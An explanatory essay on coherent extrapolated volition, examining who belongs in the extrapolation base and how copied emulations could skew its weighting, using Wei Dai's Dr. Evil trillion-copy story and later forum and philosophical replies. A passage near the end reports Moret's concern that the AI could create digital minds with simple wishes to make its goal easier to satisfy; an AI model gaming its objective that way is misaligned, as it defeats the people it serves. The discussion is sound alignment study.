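# Counting people who can be copied: membership and weight in coherent extrapolated volition

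## Pooling idealised preferences, and what it would mean to copy a person

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, if someone can build one and control its aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then act on those wishes that they shared. Yudkowsky meant it to keep programmers from imposing their own morals on everyone else.

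Any plan to pool people's idealised preferences starts from a list of people. At present nobody can appear on the list twice, because each person has one body and one mind. But a mind that ran as software could appear as many times as there were computers to run it. If each copy had the same say as anyone else, a person could gain influence over the future by copying themselves, and the best-known illustration of this worry involves a trillion copies. How serious the worry is depends on how the preferences are pooled and on what exactly a copy is.

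### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows it is in B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition, since Fred wanted the box with the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. A friend who hands him A without saying anything doesn't help him, even though Fred asked for it.

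Extrapolated volition generalises the case to what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish to be. Knowing more resolves the case of the boxes, and thinking faster rules out clumsy plans that a person would drop after another week's thought. The wish to be a different sort of person is harder to handle, and Yudkowsky gives a separate example of it. Fred now decides to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An observer who could read Fred's mind would find that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. The observer would also find that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred and would hope so more strongly over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is no part of Fred's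 volition.

In the case of the boxes, the Fred who knows the answer is almost the same man as the Fred who does not. On harder questions, the two are no longer so close. Yudkowsky imagines asking a hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of AI, what code an AI should run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become any of several different people in that time. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of such problems, which he called ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random a volition is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is today.

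To get from a person to a volition, somebody has to specify a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. It takes in what the AI knows about the person, perhaps a complete readout of the brain's state, along with whatever else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is. He describes what happens next only as "something complicated", but two minds in exactly the same state supply the same input, and so they have the same extrapolated volition, with the same spread and the same muddle. A fresh copy can therefore add to the amount of an opinion already in the pool, but it can't bring a new one.

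### From one person to everybody

CEV applies the procedure to the whole of humanity. The 2004 paper describes the result as what humanity would wish if its members "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky added the last condition because people change one another's minds, and he did not want to forecast what each person would become in isolation. The AI acts only where the resulting wishes converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, gives the example that nearly everyone might object, on reflection, to an AI turning them into paperclips, but no amount of reflection would bring them to agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The word "coherent" is a limit on what the AI acts on, not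 a prediction that people will agree, as Yudkowsky points out in a remark reproduced on the discussion forum LessWrong.

The Arbital article calls the people whose volitions go into the calculation the *extrapolation base*. Yudkowsky includes the humans alive when the AI starts, and defends this choice mainly by arguing that it is fair and gives nobody a reason to fight. Each person has equal weight. Arbital states this explicitly, while the 2004 paper says that the programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks", have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

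Even when each person has equal weight, CEV depends on how strongly and clearly people want something as well as how many want it. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the matter, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more disagree, though it falls less if the disagreement is muddled. It also rises with the strength of the emotions, or the settledness of the philosophy, behind a wish. A weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might therefore be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference among 10%. Preventing something also takes less consensus than bringing about one particular future, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to listen more carefully for a "no" than for a "yes".

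He gives no formula for any of this. If one multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, the 10% would have to care six times as much as the 60% to balance them. Weighting by strength of feeling protects a determined minority against a lukewarm majority, but not against copies, since a copy of a determined person is just as determined. Under this rule, somebody who cares six times as much as the neighbours needs only one running instance for every six of them to balance their weight.

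All of this concerns the first procedure that the AI runs, the *initial dynamic*. Its purpose is to find out what procedure people would want in its place, and it may rewrite itself or give way to something different, such as a legislature, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. Yudkowsky noticed a conflict between this purpose and his rules about coherence while he was still finishing the paper. If every large step needs wide agreement, people will find it very hard to vote out that requirement. He therefore demoted the rules to "auxiliary dynamics", arrangements that humanity might adopt later and that the first procedure should contain only if they do not obstruct it. This leaves CEV incomplete, so anyone who tests it against copies has to fill in part of it.

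If the first round gives copies too much say, a later round can rewrite the rule, but only if the people who gained from the miscount do not also control the correction. Yudkowsky relies on later correction in the case of chimpanzees. The programmers begin with the billions of humans now alive, and the majority volition decides whether to extend citizenship further. He also calls it a real possibility that, even without copies, a coherent 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A bloc of copies that was large enough at the start could do the same. The programmers also cannot leave the initial dynamic to decide how much a copy counts, because the dynamic needs some way of counting before it can decide anything.

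### Emulations, forks and merges

The copies are *emulations*, or uploads, in which a person's mind runs as software built from a scan of the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. This difference matters for counting because a thousand diary models would all reproduce the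 diarist's style, but none would contain a readout of the diarist's mind to extrapolate from.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers the central nervous system of one male fruit fly. La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Hobbyists soon used the map to play video games, and the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly, because such a map records the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or speed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is likely "a few decades" away.

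Zanichelli and colleagues explain that mapping a brain synapse by synapse is currently destructive, because technicians fix the tissue after death and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. If emulation works, the first emulation of a person made this way would have no living original. Duplication would come later and would amount to copying a file.

A *stored file* records the state of a mind at one instant. It runs no computation, so it forms no new opinions and the ones it records don't change. A *running copy* exists once a computer loads the file and starts updating that state. Two running copies of one file begin alike, and they would stay alike on perfectly deterministic hardware with identical inputs. This condition is hard to meet. Yudkowsky, discussing how well an AI could predict people, writes that quantum events would prevent perfect prediction unless the people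 were uploads on hardware cut off from all measurement of the outside world. In ordinary use, a single conversation would be enough to make the two copies differ, and from then on they are *diverged copies*. Each has memories that the other lacks, and in time they may have different convictions.

A copy is a second instance of the same mind, identical when it is made but able to diverge afterwards. To *fork* a mind is to split one running instance into several, and to *merge* is to combine several into one. Forking requires only the file and a second computer. Merging is easy only while the copies are identical, because deleting one then loses nothing. Once they have diverged, somebody has to decide how to combine their memories and opinions, and the idea of an emulation does not include a method for doing so.

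A person with ten thousand stored backups and one running instance seems to be one person, and a rule that counted files would let people gain influence by buying disk space. But inactivity alone can't be the reason to exclude a file from the extrapolation base. The Arbital article includes retrievable cryonics patients, if there are any, among the people whose volitions the AI should extrapolate, and their minds are inactive too.

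### Membership, individuation and weight

Counting copies raises three questions: who is in the base (*membership*), how many individuals a set of copies contains (*individuation*), and how much each individual counts (*weight*). A person's total influence is the number of individuals that their copies make up within the base, multiplied by the weight of each.

People easily confuse the questions of who is included, what counts as one individual, and how much weight each individual gets, because the second question never comes up when everyone has one body. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asks how one would define an "individual", but his answer, to start with living humans and leave chimpanzees for later, is about membership. A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article lists rival ways to "assign weight": equally among the living, equally among all humans who have ever lived, or according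 to people's current influence in the world. Only the last departs from equal weight, while the first two differ in who is included.

Even in a very small population, the answers lead to different outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only two members, and the AI has to decide whether a valley becomes forest or stays meadow. Ann wants forest and Ben wants meadow, equally strongly. Each has an *impersonal preference*, a wish about how the world should be, which all copies of a person share. A wish for a cabin of one's own would be different, because each copy would want the cabin for itself. The side with more total weight wins, and in a tie the AI leaves the valley alone. (Real CEV would require more agreement than this, but the rule keeps the arithmetic simple.) With one person on each side, there is a tie, so the AI leaves the valley alone.

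Ben is an emulation, and he has himself duplicated before the AI runs. In the computer's log, the instance that was already running is Ben 1 and the new one is Ben 2. The starting point is the *head count*, the rule that every individual in the base has weight one, with both Bens in the base as two individuals. Meadow now wins by two to one. Each of the next three rows of the table changes only one of the three answers.

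| How the AI counts | Both Bens want meadow | Ben 2 has come to prefer forest |
|---|---|---|
| Both Bens in the base, two individuals, weight 1 each | Meadow 2, forest 1: meadow | Meadow 1, forest 2: forest |
| Membership changed: Ben 2 is outside the base | Meadow 1, forest 1: tie | Meadow 1, forest 1: tie |
| Individuation changed: the two Bens are one individual | Meadow 1, forest 1: tie | No clear total |
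| Weight changed: each Ben has weight ½ | Meadow 1, forest 1: tie | Meadow ½, forest 1½: forest |

As long as the Bens agree, any one of the three changes is enough to cancel what Ben gained from the duplication. This partly explains why the questions look like one question, since someone who only wants to stop Ben from gaining can choose any of the answers. One could even reduce membership to weight by giving everyone outside the base a weight of zero.

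The last column shows the consequences of the choice. Ben 2 has spent a year among trees and changed his mind. If he is outside the base, his change of mind has no effect and the valley stays as it is. If each Ben has half a vote, Ben 2's half goes to Ann's side and she gets her forest. Excluding Ben 2 also depends on a log entry, since nothing in the two Bens' minds at the moment of duplication showed which was the newcomer.

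Treating the Bens as one individual gives the oddest result. That individual now wants both meadow and forest, which is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. Under his rule that muddled opposition counts for less, Ann would probably win, although one running mind still opposes her as firmly as before. The obvious reply is that two minds with opposite convictions are no longer one individual. Anyone who gives that reply has changed their answer about what counts as one individual partway through, and needs to explain whether the change happened at the first separate memory or only at the first disagreement about the valley.

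## The trillion-copy example

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote a very short story about how somebody might exploit CEV. In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute to build the first machine intelligence. The institute's AI is in its final tests and will start running CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan and emulate brains, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up.

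Then he realizes he may not have to. CEV gives equal weight to every human being, and he feels sure that an upload counts as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, the rest of humanity would together have less than 1% of the weight, which he could accept, though he would rather they had none.

Dr. Evil's disks have room for only a few hundred uploads, so he turns to compression. A trillion identical files take up little more space than one, because the archive has to hold the mind only once. But he doubts that identical entries in an archive would count as separate people under CEV. To be safe, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it. The copies still share almost all their information, and all trillion just fit. Dr. Evil waits for the following week, and Dai ends the story before the AI has counted anybody.

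Dai gives no file sizes, but a rough calculation shows that the compression could work. If an upload took up a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and Dr. Evil had 300 petabytes of storage, he could store one complete mind and have 299 petabytes left for the differences, or about 300 kilobytes per copy. That is as much as the text of a short novel. He could tell the copies apart with far less data, for instance by showing each one a different twelve-digit number.

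Computing time would be harder to find. A copy has an experience only if a computer runs it for a while, and one second each for a trillion copies adds up to nearly 32,000 years of emulated life. Dr. Evil has only a week, and his emulations run slowly. He could instead write an invented memory directly into each file, but whether a false memory makes a copy a separate person depends on what one thinks a person is.

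### What the copies gain

A puzzle from two years before Dai's story uses the same trick on a smaller scale. Three people are about to share a pie equally. One of them, Zaire, divides himself in two, and each of the two claims a quarter of the pie. They then merge, and Zaire has half the pie instead of a third.

If one person has N copies in the base and there are P other people, all with a weight of one, that person's share of the total is N/(N+P). Zaire's share is 2/(2+2). With 8 billion other people in the base, Dr. Evil's share grows as follows.

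| Copies of Dr. Evil | His share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.000004% |
| 80 million | 1% |
| 8 billion | 50% |
| 72 billion | 90% |
| 792 billion | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 99.2% |

Dr. Evil's disks would gain him practically nothing without compression, but with it he has more copies than he needs. If everyone else were split 51 to 49 in a straight vote, 160 million copies would be enough to cancel the majority's lead. With 8 billion, he would match the rest of humanity in number. The last 208 billion of his trillion copies raise his share of the total by only a fifth of a percentage point. At the full trillion, each ordinary person's share is 1/126 of what it was before.

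Since the share depends only on the ratio of N to P, Dr. Evil could also increase it by killing people. But with 300 uploads, he would have to leave only two or three other people alive to get the same share as he does with a trillion copies. Copying himself gives him that share without hurting anybody before the AI starts.

### What the argument assumes

Dr. Evil's plan gives him control only if all of these premises hold:

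1. Uploads are human and belong in the extrapolation base.
2. Each copy is a separate individual.
3. A copy counts even while it sits in storage.
4. Every individual has the same weight.
5. The copies all want the same thing.
6. They still want it after extrapolation.

Excluding uploads would defeat Dr. Evil. But if the scan was destructive, an uploaded person has no living original to represent them. Someone who uploaded to escape a fatal illness and never copied themselves would lose their only say in the future because of what Dr. Evil did.

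One could include uploads but count all of Dr. Evil's copies as one individual. This is most appealing while the copies are almost identical. It becomes harder to defend when, as in the example of Ann and Ben's valley, two copies hold opposite convictions but still count as one individual. The programmers would then need a rule for when copies become separate people, and Dr. Evil could read the rule and give his copies whatever differences it required. In the story, he already gives them unique experiences.

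Counting only running minds would stop this Dr. Evil, who can't afford to run a trillion copies, but a richer villain could get around the rule by buying more computers. The rule would also exclude cryonics patients and anyone whose emulation was paused on the day of the count.

Giving each copy less than a full vote means abandoning equal weight. Once the programmers assign different weights to different people, everybody has a reason to lobby for a formula that favours them. The programmers would also have to explain to a copy that had lived its own life for thirty years why it still counted for less than its neighbours.

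One can accept all six premises and the conclusion. On this view, if nearly all conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, then what Dr. Evil wants matters most, and CEV is right to provide it. Dai instead offered the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and count everyone's equally.

The example depends on two predictions about Dr. Evil's mind, that his copies will agree with each other and that extrapolation will not change their wish. If either is wrong, CEV may be safe from him without any change to its rules.

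### A trillion rivals

If Dr. Evil wants to rule the world himself, each of his copies wants to rule it himself too. A proposal to make any one of them ruler has one supporter among the trillion and 999,999,999,999 opponents. Some of Dai's readers concluded that the copies would cancel one another out and that the other 1% of the base would decide, since ordinary people agree about some things.

The copies' wishes would not cancel out completely. Copies that disagree about which of them should rule can still agree that no outsider should, and CEV requires less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. A trillion rivals might therefore fail to make any one of them ruler and yet block whatever the other 8 billion people wanted. They might also look for a compromise. They could draw lots, but a Dr. Evil who hates being ruled would be unlikely to accept a lottery he was almost certain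 to lose. They might prefer to divide the world into a trillion private kingdoms.

Still, a selfish Dr. Evil has a good reason not to make the copies. He can foresee that they would be a trillion competitors as clever and ruthless as he is, each with the same claim to be the real Dr. Evil.

The copies have nothing to fight over if Dr. Evil's wish is impersonal. He may want the world run according to his ideas, no matter who runs it. He may want a Dr. Evil on the throne, no matter which one, or he may simply want the world destroyed. One of Dai's readers granted the point but thought such motives belonged in comic books and were much less likely than an ordinary hunger for power.

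That is true of wanting the world destroyed, but impersonal wishes in general are common. A believer may want all of humanity to live by her faith, and a conservationist may want the forests back even if he never walks in them. Neither would lose anything if a copy carried out the plan. People with such wishes also have the most to gain from copying themselves, so blocs of copies made for influence will tend to hold together.

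The coherence requirement offers limited protection here. It seems to exclude a villain's wishes today because they don't cohere with those of most people alive. After the copying, a wish that all the Dr. Evils share has the support of 99.2% of the base, and the other 8 billion people are the ones who don't cohere with the majority. Dr. Evil's wish might also be stronger and less muddled than theirs, and under Yudkowsky's rules both would count in its favour.

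Extrapolation could conceivably make the copies' values diverge. Each copy starts from a slightly different state, and small differences might grow as the AI works out what that copy would want after much more thought. How much they grow depends on how many directions one person's values could take. In the discussion of Dai's story, one participant guessed that the possible futures of a single mind differ far more than six billion people do. Another found this hard to believe, because he could reconcile his own conflicting moral intuitions without much trouble, whereas Israelis and Palestinians had not settled their conflict.

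If the first guess is right, even one Dr. Evil's volition has too much spread for the AI to act on, and making a trillion copies of him doesn't reduce it. But a person who goes to such lengths for a cause is probably more settled on it than most people are on anything. With the file sizes assumed above, his copies differ by at most three parts in ten billion, and those differences may be unrelated to the cause.

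### Whether extrapolation would reform him

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, expected the result to be tolerable because Dr. Evil is human and extrapolation would set aside his present intentions. On reflection, Dr. Evil might even want to undo his voting trick.

This hope depends on what kind of person Dr. Evil wishes to be. In the case of Fred and Steve, extrapolation spared Steve only because Fred already hoped to outgrow his hatred. If Dr. Evil also wishes to be kinder, extrapolation can reform him too. But if he regrets his occasional mercy, extrapolation would make him worse, because it would make him more the person he wishes to be.

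Another participant assumed, more safely, that Dr. Evil stays evil however long he reflects, perhaps because of brain damage. Nesov accepted this and suggested that the AI should leave such a mind out of the calculation, as it presumably leaves out tigers. Somebody would then have to decide who is evil before the AI had worked out what humanity would call evil on reflection, and CEV was meant to spare the programmers that sort of decision.

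Nesov had said that Dr. Evil could not infer from his current ambitions that his extrapolated self would want to rule. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the ethics of digital minds, thought this too optimistic even if Dr. Evil had no brain damage. He replied that Dr. Evil should still consider it quite likely that his extrapolated self would want to rule. Shulman thought moral philosophy has only a limited power to change desires such as the desire for status, even in very intelligent people who are interested in it. He also saw little evidence that thinking much faster or knowing much more would change these desires radically.

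The participants had almost no data to settle this. One thought people who are good at philosophy tend to favour utilitarian values over selfish ones. When somebody asked for figures, a sceptic pointed to a survey of professional philosophers in which utilitarians seemed to be a minority, though he admitted it did not directly compare utilitarians with egoists. The survey would not have settled much anyway, because a philosopher can endorse a selfless theory and still want status.

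Nesov objected that Shulman could infer little from people's daily habits about what they would want done with the whole world, because the two are so different. Dai asked how, if everyday behaviour is such poor evidence, Nesov could know that the extrapolated wishes of even the worst human being would not be so bad.

Nesov replied that even the most twisted person probably has some sympathy, and so cares to some extent about what other people want. An AI carrying out that person's wishes would therefore set aside part of the universe for everyone else. That part might be orders of magnitude smaller than the person's own share, but Nesov still thought it would be sizable. Mentioning what was then happening in Congo, Dai answered that people also have wishes that conflict with sympathy, including the wish to see their enemies suffer, and that these would override a weak sympathy.

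Their disagreement comes down to whether Dr. Evil is greedy or cruel. If sympathy makes up a thousandth of what he cares about and greed the rest, the AI can give him 99.9% of the universe and leave the remainder to 8 billion people, who would have plenty of room. If he is cruel, his cruelty and his sympathy concern the same people, so the AI can't satisfy each in a different part of the universe, and the stronger wish prevails. Nesov's argument also assumes that Dr. Evil has at least a little sympathy, and Nesov gave no evidence for this beyond his own expectation.

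The prospect of reform would not discourage Dr. Evil from making the copies, either. As Nesov himself remarked, it is in Dr. Evil's interest for the AI to follhis extrapolated volition, whatever that turns out to be. Even if extrapolation made him thoroughly decent, his taste alone would still decide every question on which decent people differ.

### Copies that nobody made for the votes

Dai's readers also looked for ways to outwit Dr. Evil. The institute could keep CEV secret until it had finished, so that he never learned the date. But the public would have good reason to distrust an organisation that decided the future in secret, even if it later explained that it had done so to stop someone like Dr. Evil.

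Another reader suggested, half joking, that the AI would realise its programmers never meant to satisfy a trillion Dr. Evils. But an AI running CEV aims at what the extrapolated population wants, not what the programmers had in mind. Yudkowsky warned that "artificial intelligence" was a misleading term here and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

One reader proposed that the AI commit to deleting the copies of anyone who tried the trick, so that anyone who understood its code would know not to try. Dai asked whose preferences the AI would serve by carrying out the threat, since the copies would by then hold 99% of the weight and would rather not be deleted. The reader conceded that the AI would not delete copies that were in the base when it started, though once running it could commit to stopping later imitators.

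Secrecy and threats do nothing about people who copy themselves without trying to influence CEV. One of Dai's readers imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and works on hard problems by splitting into trillions of copies, each of which examines one hypothesis. When one copy finds the answer, he merges or discards the rest. The AI happens to count people while he is in the middle of a problem.

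With two trillion branches, the scientist holds 99.6% of the weight. If the count had been taken a day later, he might have been one man again, with one vote in 8 billion. He doesn't want to rule anyone and may be horrified by the result, but his opinions about religion, art and how people should live now outweigh everyone else's.

A rule against copying oneself to gain votes would not apply to him, because he copied himself for another purpose. Neither would a rule against counting stored files, since his branches are running. Their experiences differ because the work requires it, so he did not have to invent differences to raise the count. One could ask him to merge his branches before the AI starts, but he would have to give up his unfinished work, and somebody would have to find everyone else in his position.

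The scientist's majority might last only an afternoon, but Shulman described one that could be permanent. He compared CEV to an idealised deliberative democracy and pointed out that, once hardware is cheap, emulations with systematically unrepresentative values could quickly become the majority of the population. Nobody has to plan this. A business that needs another engineer will copy a good one if that costs less than training a new one, and so will its competitors.

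A single emulation that doubled every month would pass 8 billion copies in 33 months. A thousand people would need 8 million copies each to equal the rest of humanity. Those thousand would not be a random sample, because they would all have agreed to be scanned, had skills employers wanted, and not objected to working alongside copies of themselves. They might disagree about a great deal, but their view would prevail on any question where such people tend to think alike and differently from everyone else, such as whether it is acceptable to delete a copy when its job is done.

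These emulations also have a much better claim to be in the base than anything in Dr. Evil's archive. They are awake and have jobs, and many of them may have spent years apart from the people they were copied from. An AI that left them out would be ignoring most of the people working at the time.

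## Who belongs in the population

Yudkowsky does not say in either the 2004 paper or the Arbital article whether an emulated worker is one of the living humans whose volitions the AI should extrapolate. He defended this choice of population against people who wanted to add animals, aliens or the dead, or to keep only the contributors to the project. His reasons for rejecting these changes have implications for people who run as software.

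### All living humans

Some people would include all mammals in the population. On Arbital, Yudkowsky replies that they could be wrong about mammals mattering morally. If they are right, humans would come to agree on reflection, and the AI would protect animals because humans wanted it to. Even if animals do matter, nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. He imagines the animals outvoting the humans and choosing to rule as god-emperors over other animals that suffer.

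He sees that these replies prove too much, because the project's contributors could also use them to exclude the rest of humanity. The contributors could say that they might be wrong to care what strangers want, and that the strangers' extrapolated wishes might contain some horror. By that reasoning, they should extrapolate only their own volition and let the result determine whether to add anyone else.

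Yudkowsky treats the public differently from other mammals for a political reason, which is that only people can sponsor the project, tolerate it, or turn against it if it ignores them. He also regards "everyone alive" as a *Schelling point*, an answer that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. A vegan who wants animals included is asking the programmers to side with her against a neighbour who doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky thinks it fairer for her to use some of her own influence to protect animals. He expects that to be enough, because once a superintelligence could provide for people, few of them would gain much from hurting animals.

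In 2004, Yudkowsky argued against limiting the population to the project's contributors by imagining that the programmers belong to al-Qaeda. They are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, so they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. They could more reasonably hope to persuade him to include the whole world, and then they ought to do the same. Yudkowsky treats personal ambition in a similar way. Anyone may recommend a general policy to him, but he deletes the adviser's name from it before reading, and few people would advise him to hand the world to a stranger.

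A much wider base would cover every sapient being the AI believes exists anywhere, including in other universes. Arbital gives the same answers to this proposal as to including mammals. Many of those beings might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive, and none of them is here to withdraw support.

Excluding the dead is harder to justify, because their values are probably close to ours and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the work. Yudkowsky still excludes them, citing the simplicity of "people who are still alive" and the fact that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out. If a supermajority later thinks it would be just to include Szilard, the AI can do so.

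Young children, uncontacted tribes and retrievable cryonics patients can't rebuke anyone either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He thinks it is worse to ignore the powerless living than the powerless dead, partly because the living will have to live in the future the AI shapes. Leaving them out might also offend their relatives, and exceptions would complicate the boundary. The 2004 paper also discusses a difficulty with infants. The idea that a baby will become an adult human is in its genes and its parents' minds but not in its own mind, so an AI that followed only the baby's volition might turn it into some sort of super-infant. CEV includes the baby's volition but also counts the adults' wishes for it.

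These reasons don't all support including the same groups. Including those who can protest would leave out infants, while including those who will live in the future would let in chimpanzees. If babies are included because their relatives can take offence on their behalf, the same reasoning applies to pigs, since vegans can take offence for them. In a comment beneath the Arbital article, a reader questions whether any base is a strong Schelling point. The reader imagines a mother of many children who wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, and sees no reason why she should give way to anyone else.

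Most of Yudkowsky's reasons favour including emulations. An emulation with a job can support or oppose the project, will live in the future, and may have a family. Its wishes are no more alien than those of the person it came from. His appeal to simplicity gives less support, because "everyone alive" stops being an obvious boundary once people disagree about whether an emulation is alive.

### Starting narrow

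Yudkowsky's main argument for starting with a small population is that the programmers would not have to settle membership permanently at the first attempt. This argument doesn't depend on who deserves to be included. When he raised the question of "what constitutes an 'individual'" in 2004, he left it to the living humans to "choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round. He wanted the initial dynamic to avoid irreversible steps in general, because some rules are easier to add than to remove.

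Suppose the programmers are sure that one group, the members, belongs in the population, but are unsure about another, the candidates. Wrongly excluding the candidates is usually easier to correct than wrongly including them. If the programmers start with only the members, the candidates can join as soon as the members, after extrapolation, want them to. If they start with both groups, the candidates leave only if the combined population wants them to. The candidates will usually oppose this, so removing them may require their own consent.

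Whether a wrong inclusion can be reversed depends on the size of the group. Eight billion humans could easily outvote the world's chimpanzees and remove them. They could not outvote all other mammals, who greatly outnumber them, or Dr. Evil's trillion copies, who would hold 99.2% of the weight. If removal required wide agreement instead of a bare majority, a much smaller group could block its own removal. The argument is therefore much stronger against copies than against chimpanzees, the example Yudkowsky used.

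But if the programmers wrongly exclude a group such as uploads, the mistake can be corrected only if the people they included want to correct it. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that a majority would disenfranchise fellow members, and such a majority might not be generous to outsiders.

Extrapolation would help in some cases. If people refuse to admit uploads because they think software can't be conscious, and they are mistaken, knowing more would change their minds. If they resent uploads for taking their jobs, they might outgrow the resentment. But some people may understand what uploads are and still prefer to keep control, and extrapolation might not change that preference.

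Even a population friendly to uploads might not admit them. It could want uploads to have safe and happy lives without wanting them to have any say in the future, much as a vegan can want pigs to live well without wanting to give them a vote. The uploads would also have no part in the first round, which decides how every later round will work.

### Sentient beings from the start

The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks goodwill is too weak a safeguard. In 2023 he proposed *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI extrapolates the volition of every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds that have good or bad experiences. Since nobody can be certain which beings are sentient, he would include any with a non-negligible chance of being so.

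Moret compares CEV with a scheme that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might, on reflection, care about women's interests as much as their own, in which case women would lose nothing, but Moret thinks the risk that they wouldn't is reason enough to prefer a base that includes everyone. He thinks animals and digital minds face the same kind of risk under CEV, but a greater one. Humans tend to care less about beings unlike them, and they already raise and kill animals in factory farms for the taste of the meat.

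Future suffering could also be on a larger scale than anything on Earth today. A civilisation might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations so detailed that the creatures in them could suffer. Digital minds are especially at risk because they are easy to copy and people may not recognise their distress. If the victims are in the base, their wish for the suffering to stop counts directly, whether or not any human shares it.

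Moret answers the worry about strange animal preferences by pointing out that all of a predator's prey would oppose its wish to hunt. This answer works for wishes whose victims are also in the extrapolation base. It is less reassuring about wishes that hurt nobody but take up space. If half the weight belonged to extrapolated spiders, half the future might go to things that no human could see the point of.

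Moret also noticed that the AI itself could add members to the base to make its goal easier to meet. If it aimed to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create billions of digital minds with simple wishes and grant those. He therefore proposes that it serve only the beings who exist at the time of each decision. Newcomers would join the base once they existed, but the current members would decide whether to create them, knowing that each newcomer would count.

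This wouldn't stop Dr. Evil, who makes his copies before the AI runs, when there is no extrapolated population to refuse them. If the copies are running, they are as sentient as he is, so Moret's rule admits them all. A thousand copies can suffer a thousand times as much as one, which is a good reason to count each one's wish not to suffer, but a much weaker reason to count their shared opinion about religion or art a thousand times.

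Moret doesn't claim that the programmers should definitely attempt his version. An attempt that went slightly wrong might fill the world with digital minds and misjudge what they feel, whereas an AI that cared less about such minds might never create them. People who want a human-only base might also resist so strongly that animals end up worse off than under ordinary CEV.

Some people defend the human base on practical grounds. In their view, the base should include the people whose cooperation the project needs, and animals can rely on the humans who care about them. Working emulations would then have a strong claim to be included, since they could refuse to cooperate or build an AI of their own. But a mind locked on somebody's disk would have no claim, however badly its owner treated it.

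### Biological people first

In the comments on Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a user called Blueberry applied the idea of starting with a narrow population to the problem of copies. The first round would include only naturally born, biological adults who were not mentally ill and had never uploaded or duplicated themselves. Their extrapolated volition would then decide whether to let in anyone else.

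Blueberry used "naturally born" to mean conceived through intercourse without technological help, which excluded anyone born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). NancyLebovitz, another commenter, asked about artificial wombs, and then about turkey basters, which people can use for insemination at home. Blueberry would also exclude babies conceived with turkey basters, but conceded that they were probably not a threat. A third commenter complained that the rule included people with random mutations but excluded anyone whose genes someone had carefully chosen. Others doubted that anyone could come up with a usable definition of mental illness.

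Lebovitz objected that many of the people Blueberry would leave out are no different from anyone else, and that building the distinction into something so important would encourage prejudice. Blueberry answered that those people would lose nothing, because the first round would add them. But if the first round included ten trillion hacked humans by mistake, Blueberry argued, "it will be too late to remove them".

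Blueberry is right about ten trillion copies, but nobody can produce ten trillion IVF babies. Lebovitz suggested that it would be enough to require that a person had developed in a human womb. IVF babies meet that condition and uploads don't. It works because wombs limit how fast anyone can make new people, not because there is anything special about them. (She thought that even this might cause political trouble if artificial wombs existed.)

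Admitting only adults makes anyone who creates people to gain votes wait nearly two more decades, but it excludes children, whom Yudkowsky includes. Lebovitz thought children might know things about their own needs that adults have mostly forgotten. Blueberry expected extrapolation to solve this problem, since the extrapolated adults would remember more.

Biology is also a poor test of whether someone is a copy. One commenter asked what would happen if he transferred his brain state to another human body. He would still be biological, and so would a hundred copies of him in a hundred bodies.

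Blueberry's rule is hardest on people who survive only as uploads. Suppose Carla escaped a fatal illness through a destructive scan and has never copied herself. The rule leaves her out of the first round because she now exists as software. If she had paid to have her body frozen instead, Yudkowsky would include her as long as somebody could retrieve her.

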